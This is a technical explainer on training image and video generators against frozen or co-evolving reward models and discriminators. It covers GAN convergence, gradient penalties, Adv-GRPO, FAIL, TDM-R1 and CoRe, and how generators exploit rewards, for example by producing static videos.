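*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) analysed almost the same system, called the Dirac-GAN, in which all the real data sit at a single point and so do all the generated data. The paper proved that the pair follows a perfect orbit when the steps are infinitely small, and that simultaneous updates move it outwards at any learning rate.

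Most co-evolving methods instead update the two networks in turn. In the Dirac-GAN, alternating updates with a small enough step size remove the outward drift, but the networks still cycle. The same analysis covers several discriminator steps per generator step, so the ten-to-one ratio that Su and colleagues used in CoRe would not by itself end the cycling in this system.

The discriminator's objective causes this change. When θ = 0, photographs and generated pictures get the same average score whatever the value of w, so nothing pushes w towards zero. Any slope left over from earlier training persists and moves the generator away from the right answer.

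A gradient penalty fixes this. It adds (γ/2) times the squared slope of the discriminator's score with respect to the image to the discriminator's loss. Here that slope is w, so the penalty adds a damping term, −γw, to the update of w. The rotation disappears once γ reaches 2, but stronger damping can slow convergence. With γ = 10, θ is still 0.037 after 100 steps, about ten times as far from 0 as with γ = 1. Damping this strong keeps w close to −θ/10, which makes the reward too weak to move the generator quickly.

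Mescheder and colleagues also proved that full-sized GANs converge with such a penalty if training starts close enough to the solution, the learning rates are small and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. In their experiments on ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes, training without the penalty soon collapsed to a few kinds of image. The penalty kept training stable, and it also worked for faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels.

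A method that fails to converge can still produce good images. WGAN-GP, a popular method, never converges in the Dirac-GAN but trained well on real images. Mescheder and colleagues suggest that it may circle close enough to the solution for the images to be good.

### A faster scorer

Another common remedy is to let the discriminator learn faster than the generator. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave each network its own learning rate and proved that training then converges to a local Nash equilibrium, where neither network can improve by making a small change on its own. The proof relies on the generator changing so slowly that it is almost stationary while the discriminator learns. The discriminator can then settle before the generator has moved much, so the generator always learns from a nearly up-to-date score. If the generator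 moves too fast, it keeps pushing the discriminator into new regions before training has used what the discriminator learned in the old ones.

The proof requires the discriminator to converge when the generator is held fixed. The undamped example fails this condition because, with θ held at 0.5, w falls by 0.05 at every step without stopping. Consistent with this, Mescheder and colleagues found that two learning rates did not help the Dirac-GAN converge.

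With damping, w settles at −θ/γ. A slow generator then follows θ′ = −θ/γ, so θ decays to 0 without circling. A faster scorer therefore helps only if it can settle, which damping allows. Heusel and colleagues similarly note that weight decay, a small penalty on the size of a network's weights, can ensure that this condition holds.

The theorem also requires both learning rates to shrink during training, with the generator's shrinking faster, which excludes a constant ratio such as ten to one. When the two networks learn at the same pace, training is only guaranteed to keep returning to a region around the solution, which can be very large. In practice, separate learning rates improved on conventional GAN training for four image datasets and one text dataset, so they seem useful even when the proof's conditions aren't met.

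### Loops that confirm themselves

Friction on the scorer does not prevent runaway growth when the scorer learns to favor what the policy already produces. With w′ = θ − w, θ still reaches about 180 after 100 steps. Adding a KL pull on the generator is not always enough either. If the generator follows θ′ = w − βθ and the scorer follows w′ = θ − γw, the pair returns to 0 only when βγ is greater than 1, so the KL pull and the friction together must outweigh the feedback between the networks.

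When the generator produces too much red, a discriminator lowers the reward for red, whereas a self-confirming scorer raises it. No reward model has a rule this simple, but one trained on its own favourable scores, with no external reference, could form the same kind of feedback loop.

The average score, wθ, is a poor guide in both cases. In the runaway loop, it rises faster and faster while the pictures get worse. In the undamped adversarial loop, it rises, falls and turns negative every half-circle, even though both networks follow their own gradients correctly.

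### Simplifications in the example

The example exaggerates how easily a discriminator circles, because its pictures affect the discriminator only through their average and its loss is linear. With the original GAN loss and data that vary around their mean, damping appears without any added penalty. If photographs and generated pictures both have variance one, the discriminator near the solution follows w′ = ½(−θ − w), which is the damped rule with γ = 1 at half speed. But natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, and Mescheder and colleagues attribute GAN instability to the directions with no variation.

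GRPO would also change the motion, because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of w and leaves only its sign. The generator would keep moving at full speed even when w was close to zero, so it would tend to jitter around the solution.

A single number also cannot represent a loss of variety or the many ways a large generator can find images that a scorer overrates. The example treats the average of the photographs as the right answer, but people might prefer slightly redder bicycles.

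### Training the discriminator only once

A discriminator used as a reward does not have to change with the generator. In *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) train a discriminator before reinforcement learning begins and then freeze it. Their method, Discriminator-Guided RL, aims to make a generator match its training data more closely without human preference labels.

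Let q(x) be the probability of image x in the data. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real images and images from the original model, its best possible estimate that x is real is

D(x) = q(x) / (q(x) + p_base(x)).

Dividing D by 1 − D and taking the logarithm gives log(q(x) / p_base(x)). For example, an image that is twice as common in the data as in the original model's output has D = 2/3 and a reward of log 2, or 0.69. An image that is more common in the original model's output than in the data has a negative reward.

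Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy, p_base exp(λr) / Z, gives

p* = p_base (q / p_base)^λ / Z.

At λ = 1 the original model cancels and p* = q, so the optimum under the frozen reward is exactly the data distribution. In theory, the reward therefore doesn't need retraining.

In practice, the ratio is hard to estimate from pixels because a discriminator can distinguish real images from generated ones by tiny artifacts unrelated to visible quality. Beltran-Velez and colleagues therefore extract features from every image with DINOv2, a frozen network, and train only a linear classifier on those features. A discriminator trained from scratch distinguished real from generated images with 95% accuracy, but it was the worst reward they compared. Because DINOv2 stays frozen, however, the reward cannot correct faults that the network's features do not capture.

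They tested the method on four ImageNet generators. The table below gives results for one of them, SiT. FID (Heusel et al., 2017) compares the statistics of generated and real images using features from an older network, Inception, and lower is better. The DINOv3 distance does the same with newer features. Guidance is a sampling technique that exaggerates the effect of the class label, and most generators rely on it for their best images.

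| SiT | Original model | λ = 1 | Best λ for each measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID, no guidance | 9.38 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| FID, best guidance | 1.50 | 2.43 | 1.78 |
| DINOv3 distance, no guidance | 88.2 | 43.8 | 19.3 |
| DINOv3 distance, best guidance | 21.6 | 18.3 | 16.4 |

Tuning produces large gains without guidance but much smaller ones with it, and the original model still has a better FID with guidance. Across the four generators and four sets of features, tuning improved results in all 16 comparisons without guidance and in 14 of 16 with it.

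Two further checks used models that were not involved in training the discriminator or the generator. With λ = 10, all four generators scored higher on four models of human preference, including ImageReward and PickScore. The improved generators were also a better starting point for ordinary preference training. After training with ImageReward, they scored higher on HPSv2 for a similar amount of drift in brightness, saturation and contrast.

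The choice of λ = 10 is odd in theory because it should push the generator far past the photographs. If the original model's pictures average 1, the photographs average 0 and both have variance one, the frozen reward has a slope of −1. The optimum then has a mean of 1 − λ, which is 0 for λ = 1 but −9 for λ = 10. Yet distances in DINOv2 features were lowest with λ between 5 and 10. One probable reason is that these runs included a gradient penalty on the discriminator, which flattens the reward. Reinforcement learning also lasted only 3,000 steps, so the generator may have stopped well short of the optimum.

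Some runs did overshoot, though. At λ = 10 without the gradient penalty, one generator collapsed onto a few high-scoring kinds of image. With the penalty, the images still became less varied at λ = 20, and by λ = 40 the generator had overfitted to the reward.

A frozen discriminator cannot correct this, because it is never trained on the new policy's outputs. Beltran-Velez and colleagues trained theirs once and did not test refitting it to the improved generator. They present the single fit as an advantage because it avoids the instability of alternating training.

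### What changes when the discriminator is retrained

A discriminator that keeps learning compares the data with the current policy p_θ, so its ideal reward is

r(x) = log( q(x) / p_θ(x) ).

The policy's average reward is then −KL(p_θ ‖ q), which reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy matches the data (p_θ = q). At that point, a perfectly trained discriminator gives every image the same reward, log 1 = 0, whereas the frozen one still scores some images higher than others.

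Near that point, GRPO magnifies the small, mostly random differences that remain between scores, so training has to stop or take very small steps.

Adding a KL penalty of weight β changes where training ends. The objective becomes

−KL(p ‖ q) − β KL(p ‖ p_base).

Writing out both terms and collecting the logarithms gives

E[ log q + β log p_base − (1 + β) log p ].

As in the previous section, this is highest when p is proportional to the part that does not depend on the policy, here raised to the power 1/(1 + β):

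p* = q^(1/(1+β)) p_base^(β/(1+β)) / Z.

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of the two distributions' logarithms. With β = 1, it weights the data and the original model equally. A policy trained on the frozen reward with the same penalty matches the data distribution, because β = 1 means λ = 1.

In the colour example, if the original model's pictures again average 1 and the photographs average 0, the geometric mixture has a mean of β/(1 + β). The damped game from earlier gives the same mean. With γ = 1, the scorer settles at w = −θ, which is the slope of log(q / p_θ) for these distributions. The generator stops where −θ balances the pull β(θ − 1) towards the original model, which happens at θ = β/(1 + β).

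| KL weight β | Final mean, discriminator frozen | Final mean, discriminator retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.09 |

The frozen reward is better when β is exactly right, but very bad when β is too small. With the retrained reward, the optimal policy never overshoots the data. Weakening the penalty brings the policy closer to the data, but any penalty keeps it from matching the data fully. Both columns assume perfect discriminators, and the last column also assumes that the game converges.

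### Refitting in rounds

Developers can also refit the discriminator between rounds, like the refreshed reward models described earlier. Within each round the reward is log(q / p_t), where p_t is the policy at the start of the round. If a KL penalty of weight κ ties the new policy to p_t, the round's optimum is

p_{t+1} = p_t (q / p_t)^(1/κ) / Z.

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) derives this update for SPIN, a method that trains a language model to tell human-written answers from its own previous ones. In the colour example, the update multiplies θ by 1 − 1/κ in every round. With κ = 2, the distance to the photographs halves each round, and with κ = 1 it reaches zero after one round. With κ = 0.5, the mean alternates between 1 and −1 forever, and with smaller values of κ the jumps grow. The policy can therefore cycle even when the reward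 is frozen within each round, because it can overshoot repeatedly if it moves too far each time.

Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, report that SPIN is unstable in practice. They note that its released code draws the model's answers from the last two rounds, while the published algorithm uses only the latest. In their tests on a 2-billion-parameter language model, this mixing was necessary, and averaging over all earlier rounds also looked promising from the third round onwards. A longer history smooths changes in the opponent, so one bad round affects the training signal less.

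Alami and colleagues also tried penalising the distance from both the previous policy and the original model. The two penalties combine into a single penalty on the distance from a geometric mixture of those models. With the reward log(q / p_t), the penalty for moving away from the previous policy affects only how fast training moves, because it vanishes once the policy stops changing. The penalty for moving away from the original model affects where training ends. They found that adding this second penalty helped on some tasks but not all.

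*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that repeated refitting can work for images. The method takes the ratio between the probabilities that the new model and a frozen reference copy give to an image. It trains this ratio to separate real images from the copy's images, so it needs no separate discriminator. The improved model can then become the reference for another round, and each round takes less than 1% as much training as the original run. Without guidance, FID fell from 1.79 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on ImageNet from 1.58 to 0.97 at 64 × 64 pixels and from 1.96 to 1.26 at 512 × 512.

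These generators were already much closer to the data than unguided SiT, and they learned from a classification loss instead of reinforcement learning, so we cannot tell from the results whether refitting would have improved Discriminator-Guided RL. The results do show that a scorer can change from round to round while the images keep getting closer to the data. Zheng and colleagues also derive the same kind of power law for a single round, in which a scaling factor below 1 moves the optimum past the data, as a small κ does here.

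## How is a reward model trained alongside an image generator?

Developers can update a reward model during a single GRPO run instead of waiting until the end of a round to refit it. Mao and colleagues do this with Adv-GRPO. Their policy is the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), and they train the reward model to score reference images from a second generator, Qwen-Image, above SD3's current images.

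### One cycle of Adv-GRPO

The generator's update is ordinary GRPO. It uses only two of the ten denoising steps, drawn at random from the noisier half of the process.

The reward model's update needs a reference image x_ref and a fresh image x_gen from SD3. If R(x) is its estimate, between 0 and 1, that x is a reference, the loss is

L = −log R(x_ref) − log(1 − R(x_gen)).

Suppose the reward model gives a reference bicycle 0.6 and a glaring red one from SD3 0.8. The loss is 0.51 + 1.61 = 2.12. Most of the loss comes from the second term, so the update mainly lowers the glaring picture's score. If the scores were 0.7 and 0.4, the loss would be 0.87.

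This loss treats all of SD3's images as negative examples, even the good ones. But GRPO uses only the differences between their scores, and the images that look most like the references tend to keep the highest scores. The references therefore serve as the standard for what counts as better, and nobody has to compare images during training.

In one version, the reward model starts as PickScore, which already predicts human preferences. Mao and colleagues train only the last two layers of its image encoder, with a learning rate 60 times smaller than that of the generator, SD3. They update these layers only when SD3's images score higher on average than the reference images, which they treat as a sign of reward hacking. In principle, this leaves PickScore unchanged until the generator starts to exploit it.

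The rule may have triggered retraining almost all the time. Mao and colleagues report that existing reward models give many good reference images low scores, and that SD3's images outscored the references throughout training. If those scores came from the reward model in training, the condition for retraining was always met, and the small updates never pushed SD3's scores below the references'. The rule also cannot distinguish reward hacking from real improvement, so if SD3's images became better than Qwen-Image's, retraining would still push their scores down.

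### A small head on frozen features

The other main version replaces PickScore with DINOv2, the frozen network that Beltran-Velez and colleagues also used for their discriminator. DINOv2 turns an image into one feature vector for the whole picture and one for each small patch. A classification head h, the only part of the reward model that learns, turns each vector into a score. The reward is

R(x) = 0.7 h(whole image) + 0.3 × (average of h over a random sample of patches).

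The first term mostly captures composition, and the second captures texture and detail. For both, the head learns from a hinge loss:

max(0, 1 − h(reference)) + max(0, 1 + h(generated)).

A reference that scores 0.4 adds 0.6 to the loss, while a generated image that scores −1.3 adds nothing because its score is below −1. The head can therefore converge if the generator is fixed, unlike the undamped scorer in the previous section. The head takes ten training steps for each generator step.

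The head does not receive the prompt, so it cannot detect whether an image matches the prompt. Even so, training with this reward raised SD3's text-rendering accuracy from 0.59 to 0.69 and its GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, possibly because garbled letters and merged objects also look unlike the references.

### What the raters preferred

Mao and colleagues compared Adv-GRPO with several other ways of training SD3. In the table below, each result in the Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO rows comes from a separate run trained on that column's measure, except in the row that combines both rewards.

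| Training of SD3 | PickScore | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.70 | 0.58 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21.60 | 0.68 |
| Flow-GRPO | 22.82 | 0.91 |
| Flow-GRPO with a KL penalty | 21.84 | 0.80 |
| Flow-GRPO with both rewards combined | 21.60 | 0.91 |
| Adv-GRPO | 22.78 | 0.91 |

Twelve raters also compared pairs of images generated from 100 prompts for each reward setting. They judged aesthetics, match with the prompt, and quality (coherent structure and freedom from artifacts). With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO reached almost the same score, but raters preferred Adv-GRPO's images for quality 70% of the time. The KL penalty kept PickScore close to its starting value, so it also prevented most of the gain. Results for a range of penalty strengths would make that comparison more convincing, since Mao and colleagues note that the outcome depends heavily on the strength.

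The paper reports these votes inconsistently. It describes the 70% as a result for quality in one place and for aesthetics in another. The main text counts 12,000 judgements over ten comparisons, or 1,200 each, which would give the 70% a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The appendix describes only 300 judgements. If these covered all ten comparisons, each would have about 30 votes and a margin of 16 points. The larger count fits the results better, because one of the reported win rates is 85.3%, and no share of 30 or fewer votes rounds to that figure.

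Retraining PickScore did not remove its bias. When Adv-GRPO used the retrained PickScore, raters preferred its images to the original SD3's for aesthetics 72.6% of the time but found their quality worse. Adv-GRPO with DINO as the reward model beat SD3 on all three measures, with a 72.4% win rate for aesthetics. It also won 93.5% of the quality comparisons against Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore, far more than the version with the retrained PickScore did. Replacing the reward model therefore seems to have helped more than correcting it.

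The closest comparison with a fixed reward also uses DINO. It trains Flow-GRPO to increase the similarity between the DINO features of a generated image and those of a reference. Adv-GRPO won 66.3% of comparisons on quality and 75.2% on aesthetics. However, the two rewards also differ in what they measure. A similarity score penalises a good bicycle picture for having a different layout from the reference, whereas a classifier can accept any picture that looks as if it belongs with the references. To isolate the effect of co-evolution, researchers would need to train the DINO head once, freeze it and run GRPO against it. Beltran-Velez and colleagues showed that a frozen discriminator can work as a reward, but they used other generators and real images, so we cannot infer from their results how much retraining adds here.

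The 85.3% win rate is for aesthetics, over Flow-GRPO trained for text rendering, and it is not evidence for co-evolution at all. In that setting, Adv-GRPO trains no reward model. A program reads the text in the image, and the reward combines its accuracy with the image's similarity to a reference, measured by the frozen network CLIP:

R = λ × text accuracy + (1 − λ) × CLIP similarity.

With λ = 0.5, an image with perfect text accuracy and a similarity of 0.6 scores 0.80, while one with 0.9 on both scores 0.90. The result suggests that a second fixed reward can limit the damage done by a narrow one.

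### Copying a stronger model

Adv-GRPO may also have improved SD3 by distillation, meaning that SD3 learned to imitate a better generator. *FAIL* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 84.08 for SD3 and 88.32 for Qwen-Image on DPG-Bench, a test of following detailed prompts. A reward for resembling Qwen-Image's pictures passes some of that advantage to SD3, whether or not the reward model keeps learning. The choice of reference pictures strongly affects the result. When Mao and colleagues used anime pictures as references, the same method turned SD3 into an anime generator.

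The supervised fine-tuning baseline partly addresses this concern. Raters preferred the DINO version of Adv-GRPO to the fine-tuned model more than 70% of the time on both quality and aesthetics, so the gain does not come only from training SD3 further on good images.

But fine-tuning may just be a poor way to distil. Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a copy of a generator on images from a version they had already improved with reinforcement learning. After more than 900,000 steps and 50 million images, over 150 times as many as reinforcement learning had used, the copy was still clearly worse than the improved version. Adv-GRPO could therefore beat fine-tuning even if most of its improvement came from Qwen-Image.

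Using real photographs as references would remove the stronger generator from the experiment. Beltran-Velez and colleagues showed with a frozen discriminator that this kind of reward does not require a stronger generator to copy, but it is not yet known whether a co-evolving reward does.

### Adversarial imitation on FLUX.1-dev

Ma and colleagues' method, FAIL, trains FLUX.1-dev to imitate about 13,000 images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one per prompt. A discriminator learns to tell Gemini's images from those FLUX currently generates. FAIL-PG, the variant closest to Adv-GRPO, trains the generator using only the discriminator's score, which it converts into advantages as in GRPO.

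They also ran the control missing from Adv-GRPO. They gave a reward model the same design as their discriminator, trained it to prefer Gemini's images to the policy's, and then froze it. The table gives results on two tests of prompt following, UniGen-Bench and DPG-Bench, and scores from the preference model HPSv3.

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Steps | UniGen-Bench | DPG-Bench | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
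| None | – | 51.84 | 76.74 | 8.71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 58.22 | 80.34 | 9.28 |
| Frozen reward model | 50 | 55.81 | 78.68 | 8.03 |
| Online DPO | 400 | 62.83 | 84.25 | 10.73 |
| Co-evolving discriminator (FAIL-PG) | 400 | 64.75 | 84.59 | 11.41 |

With the frozen reward model, rewards rose during training while the held-out measures got worse. The runs had different numbers of steps, but FAIL-PG was clearly ahead early on, scoring above 3.43 within 50 steps on another held-out reward model, UnifiedReward, compared with 3.23 for the frozen-reward run. This is stronger evidence for co-evolution than anything in the Adv-GRPO paper. However, FAIL also updates the policy on Gemini's images as if they were perfect outputs, which may explain part of the gap if the frozen-reward run did not do the same.

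Online DPO, which has no separate reward network, achieved about 70% of FAIL-PG's gain over fine-tuning on UniGen-Bench. It pairs each Gemini image with a new one from the policy and always prefers Gemini's. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using the policy's latest images rather than from a learned scorer. Ma and colleagues attribute FAIL-PG's remaining lead to the discriminator's graded scores, which can favour the better policy images, whereas online DPO treats every policy image as the worse of its pair.

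The distance between each model's images and Gemini's, measured in the features of a separate vision network, was 18.26 for the original FLUX, 9.60 after fine-tuning and 2.52 after adversarial training with FAIL-PG. This supports the suspicion about Adv-GRPO's baseline, since training against a discriminator can distill another model's outputs much more effectively than fine-tuning.

### Was the DINO discriminator exploited?

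Mao and colleagues write that their reward model "can largely avoid being hacked". Ma and colleagues seem to contradict this, because they suspect that the generator exploited a discriminator built on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Their suspicion concerns a different variant, FAIL-PD, which passes gradients from the discriminator back into the generator. They compared DINOv3 with discriminators built on FLUX itself and on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model:

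| Discriminator | UniGen-Bench, gradients | HPSv3, gradients | UniGen-Bench, scores only | HPSv3, scores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 60.65 | 10.28 | 64.23 | 11.30 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.70 | 12.35 | 63.33 | 11.40 |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.17 | 10.82 | 64.75 | 11.41 |

DINOv3 was the weakest discriminator when gradients passed through it, though training with it still beat supervised fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because DINOv3 does not receive the prompt and because it is a smaller network, which may make its gradients easier to exploit. When only scores were used, DINOv3 did about as well as the others, still without the prompt, so the gradients are the more likely cause. Adv-GRPO uses only scores, so DINOv3's weakness with gradients does not contradict it.

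Training stability is a bigger problem for Mao and colleagues' claim. FAIL-PG collapsed after about 450 steps, despite a KL penalty and a discriminator that was still learning. Without initial fine-tuning on Gemini's images, it could collapse within about 100 steps. Adv-GRPO's runs lasted about 1,000 steps without a reported collapse, but they used a different generator and eight references per prompt instead of one.

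Ma and colleagues found that a few images with unusually large KL values could dominate the policy's update. After they excluded any image whose KL value was more than two standard deviations above the batch average, training remained stable for 800 steps and raised the UniGen-Bench score to 65.49. The gradient-based variant was slower but was still improving after 2,000 steps. Updating the discriminator took about 1 second of each 92-second FAIL-PG step.

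### Generators that use only a few steps

Some developers train generators to produce an image in two or four denoising steps instead of dozens. *AdvDMD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines this training with a co-evolving discriminator, using the image-caption pairs from Adv-GRPO. The discriminator can score noisy latents, so each denoising step gets its own reward. Its scores are unreliable early in training, so AdvDMD postpones most GRPO updates until the generator and discriminator have improved.

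The resulting four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 84.65 on DPG-Bench, while the original model scored 84.55 with 40 steps. Training with the discriminator alone gave only 84.06. The 84.65 matches the score Wang and colleagues report after adding two fixed rewards, HPS and CLIPScore, so the fixed rewards appear to explain the small lead over the original.

A four-step generator trained with Flow-GRPO and a fixed HPS reward had a higher HPS score than the original 40-step model (0.324 against 0.282), but it scored lower on a separate measure of image quality (3.91 against 4.14), and its images looked blurred. It did not receive the few-step training that AdvDMD includes, so some of the blur may come from using only four steps and not from the fixed reward.

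*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a co-evolving reward model to train few-step image generators on rewards that have no gradient, such as a count of the objects in a picture. Existing methods for using such rewards made these generators produce blurry images. TDM-R1 therefore trains a surrogate reward, a network that learns to approximate the fixed reward and can pass gradients to the generator.

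At every iteration, the generator makes a group of images from one prompt, and the fixed reward scores them. The method calculates advantages from these scores as in GRPO and splits the group into images above and below the average. The surrogate also scores each image. Its scores are multiplied by the size of each image's advantage and added up within each set, and it learns to give the better set a higher total. For example, if the fixed reward gives four images of bicycles 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the weights are 1.34, 0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the surrogate scores the same images 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the better pair totals 0.45 × 0.2 + 1.34 × 0.5 = 0.76, and the worse pair totals 0.27. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a 62% probability that the better pair is preferred, and the update raises this probability.

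The surrogate is a diffusion model, and its reward is based on the formula behind Diffusion-DPO. An image scores highly if the surrogate assigns it a higher likelihood than a reference model does. The reference is a moving average of the surrogate's past weights, so it changes slowly and a single bad update has little effect on it. The generator then follows the surrogate's gradient, with a KL penalty that keeps its images close to those of the original many-step model.

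This raised the GenEval score of a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.61 to 0.92, compared with 0.63 for the original model using 80 network evaluations per image. All five measures of image quality and preference not used in training also rose, though some only slightly. For example, PickScore went from 22.36 to 22.39, while ImageReward went from 0.99 to 1.11.

Luo and colleagues also compared the changing surrogate with a frozen reward model on text rendering. The changing surrogate improved the generator faster and led to a better final result. The frozen model came from earlier reinforcement learning on a many-step generator, so it had not learned from the few-step generator's images. The comparison therefore shows that this mismatch hurts training, but not how well a surrogate would work if it were trained on few-step images and then frozen.

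TDM-R1 and Adv-GRPO both update a reward model on the generator's newest images, but Adv-GRPO anchors the updates to a set of reference images, while TDM-R1 anchors them to a fixed reward. Retraining in Adv-GRPO can therefore lower the score of a flaw that PickScore overrates, if the reference images lack that flaw. In TDM-R1, if the fixed reward is an object counter that counts a bicycle's reflection as a second bicycle, the surrogate reward model will learn the same error, however often it is updated.

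## What happened when fixed and changing rewards were compared on one video generator?

Unlike an image generator, a video generator can gain reward by making its videos stop moving. Su and colleagues saw this with both fixed and changing rewards when they trained the text-to-video model Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B. Their method, CoRe, keeps training the reward model and places several constraints on the generator. It kept the videos moving where simpler versions did not, but the experiments do not separate the effect of updating the reward from the effect of the constraints.

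### Why latent rewards are easy to exploit

Decoding a whole video during training takes a lot of memory. In *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models*, Mi, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran out of memory when they tried to pass gradients from a pixel-based reward back through all 81 frames. A latent reward model, which scores the compressed video without decoding it, handled all the frames in 67 GB. It can also score half-finished videos, so it can be used to train the early denoising steps that determine the motion. *DOLLAR* (2024) had already used latent reward models for video, and let developers either freeze them or train them in alternation with the generator.

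Su and colleagues found that generators exploit these models very quickly. The predicted reward stays high while picture quality and motion get worse, which they call latent reward hacking. This happens partly because latents are continuous, so training can adjust every number slightly in whichever direction raises the score. An 81-frame Wan2.1 video has about 2.1 million latent numbers. If the reward model's raw score rises by 0.0001 for each unit of change in any one of them, moving them all by 0.01 adds 2.1 to the raw score. That raises the score after the sigmoid function from 0.50 to 0.89, even though a change of 0.01 is tiny compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.

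A latent reward model scores the latents without decoding them, whereas a pixel-based reward responds to a change in the latents only if it alters the decoded picture. The reward's gradient also passes through only one denoising step before it reaches the generator's weights.

### Why still videos score well

Su and colleagues measured the damage with *VBench*, a benchmark introduced by Huang, He and colleagues (2023). Its subject-consistency measure compares the features of the main subject across frames, and background consistency does the same for the scene. Motion smoothness checks how well another model can fill in missing frames. Huang and colleagues pointed out that a completely static video can do well on such measures, so they added dynamic degree, the share of videos classified as moving. According to *Autoregressive View Model* (2026), a network estimates how far each part of the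 picture moves between frames, and the benchmark averages the largest 5% of these movements to classify the video as static or moving.

*TSD* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these measures on 240 videos from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Freezing each video at its first frame raised subject consistency from 0.954 to a perfect 1.000 and smoothness from 0.983 to 0.998. Shuffling the frames raised dynamic degree from 0.69 to 0.97. Consistency can therefore rise because the videos have stopped moving, and a high dynamic degree can come from motion that makes no sense.

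### Training against a frozen latent reward

Su and colleagues trained a latent reward model on pairs of better and worse videos, froze it, and then trained the generator to raise the reward model's score. With no other constraint on the generator, the average score reached about 0.95 out of 1 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed a grid pattern by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100.

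They then added a flow-matching anchor, which requires the generator to keep predicting the velocity accurately on videos from the training set, as in pretraining. This made the decline much slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

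Imaging quality measures faults such as blur and noise. The reward rose throughout, while the share of videos with motion fell by more than half. Even before the generator's training began, the reward model scored generated videos above those in the training set (0.67 against 0.55). By step 1,000 the gap had doubled (0.78 against 0.54), and the generated videos had become more alike in the features the reward model uses. In a longer run with the same anchor, the reward showed no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, so an anchor can also leave little room for the reward to rise.

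The choice of features affected how long a frozen reward lasted. Su and colleagues built reward models on four layers of the generator and counted the updates until dynamic degree fell below 30. The reward whose scores correlated least with imaging quality (0.37) lasted 290 updates, and the one whose scores correlated most (0.54) lasted 850. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs predicted a reward's lifespan less reliably. A reward model with 71.6% accuracy lasted 290 updates, while one with 68.2% lasted 420.

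Frozen latent rewards do not always fail like this. Mi and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 with one, and its dynamic degree on VBench rose from 68.06 to 76.39. In 2,250 comparisons, 30 professional raters preferred the resulting videos to those from three other training methods. The generator was more than ten times as large as CoRe's, the reward model learned from professional annotators' labels of motion quality, and training alternated between using the reward to update the generator and fine-tuning it on real videos. Any of these differences could explain the better result. *VELR* uses another remedy, an ensemble of latent reward models that also estimates the reward's uncertainty.

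### How CoRe trains the reward and the generator

CoRe's reward model is a small head that takes features from the eighth block of the generator's network as input. For each prompt, the training data contain a better reference video x⁺ and a worse one x⁻. The generator partly denoises its own video for the same prompt, producing a noisy latent x̂. CoRe then adds noise to the reference videos to match the noise level of x̂, so the head cannot use the amount of noise to distinguish the three.

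If ℓ is the head's raw score, its loss is

L_R = log(1 + exp(ℓ(x̂) − ℓ(x⁺))) + 0.5 log(1 + exp(ℓ(x⁻) − ℓ(x⁺))).

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses, so the head learns to score the better reference above both the generated video and the worse reference. For example, if the better reference scores 0.5, the worse one 0.1 and the generated video 0.7, the loss is 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.51 = 1.05. Most of the loss comes from the first term, because the generated video scores higher than the better reference.

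Su and colleagues added the worse references because an ordinary discriminator can rely on tiny artifacts unrelated to quality. A head that must also rank the references has to learn something about quality, and it can keep learning this even when the generated videos are hard to distinguish from the references.

After ten updates to the head, each with a fresh generated video, the generator takes one step on its own loss:

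L_G = max(0, ℓ(x⁺) − ℓ(x̂)) + λₖ [1 − exp(−d² / 2s²)] + 1.5 L_FM.

The first term sets a relative target, pushing the generator only while the generated video scores below the better reference. Su and colleagues' earlier runs used an absolute target score of 0.9. The head scored both kinds of video near 0.55, so the generator never reached 0.9 and the reward kept pushing it at every step. With the relative target, the reward term was zero on 44% of the generator's steps.

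The middle term is the kernel anchor. d is the distance between the head's features for the generated video and for the better reference, and s sets how quickly the penalty grows with distance. The penalty is zero when the features match and levels off at λₖ when they are far apart. L_FM is the flow-matching loss on the reference videos.

CoRe evaluates the generator using a running average of its weights. At each step, the average keeps 99% of its previous value and takes 1% from the new weights. This smooths out sudden changes, but in a short run it also keeps the averaged weights close to the starting weights. After 100 steps, the starting weights still make up about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) of the average.

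### One network generates the video and supplies the features

Because the generator and the reward head share features, a generator update can raise the score without improving the video. An absolute target rewards this as much as a real improvement. With a relative target, a feature change that raised every score equally would bring no lasting gain, because the reference video's score would also be higher at the next step. The flow-matching anchor also slows the drift, since the features must still support accurate denoising. The next ten head updates then fit the head to the updated features. But the earlier colour example showed that a faster scorer does not by itself make the two networks settle.

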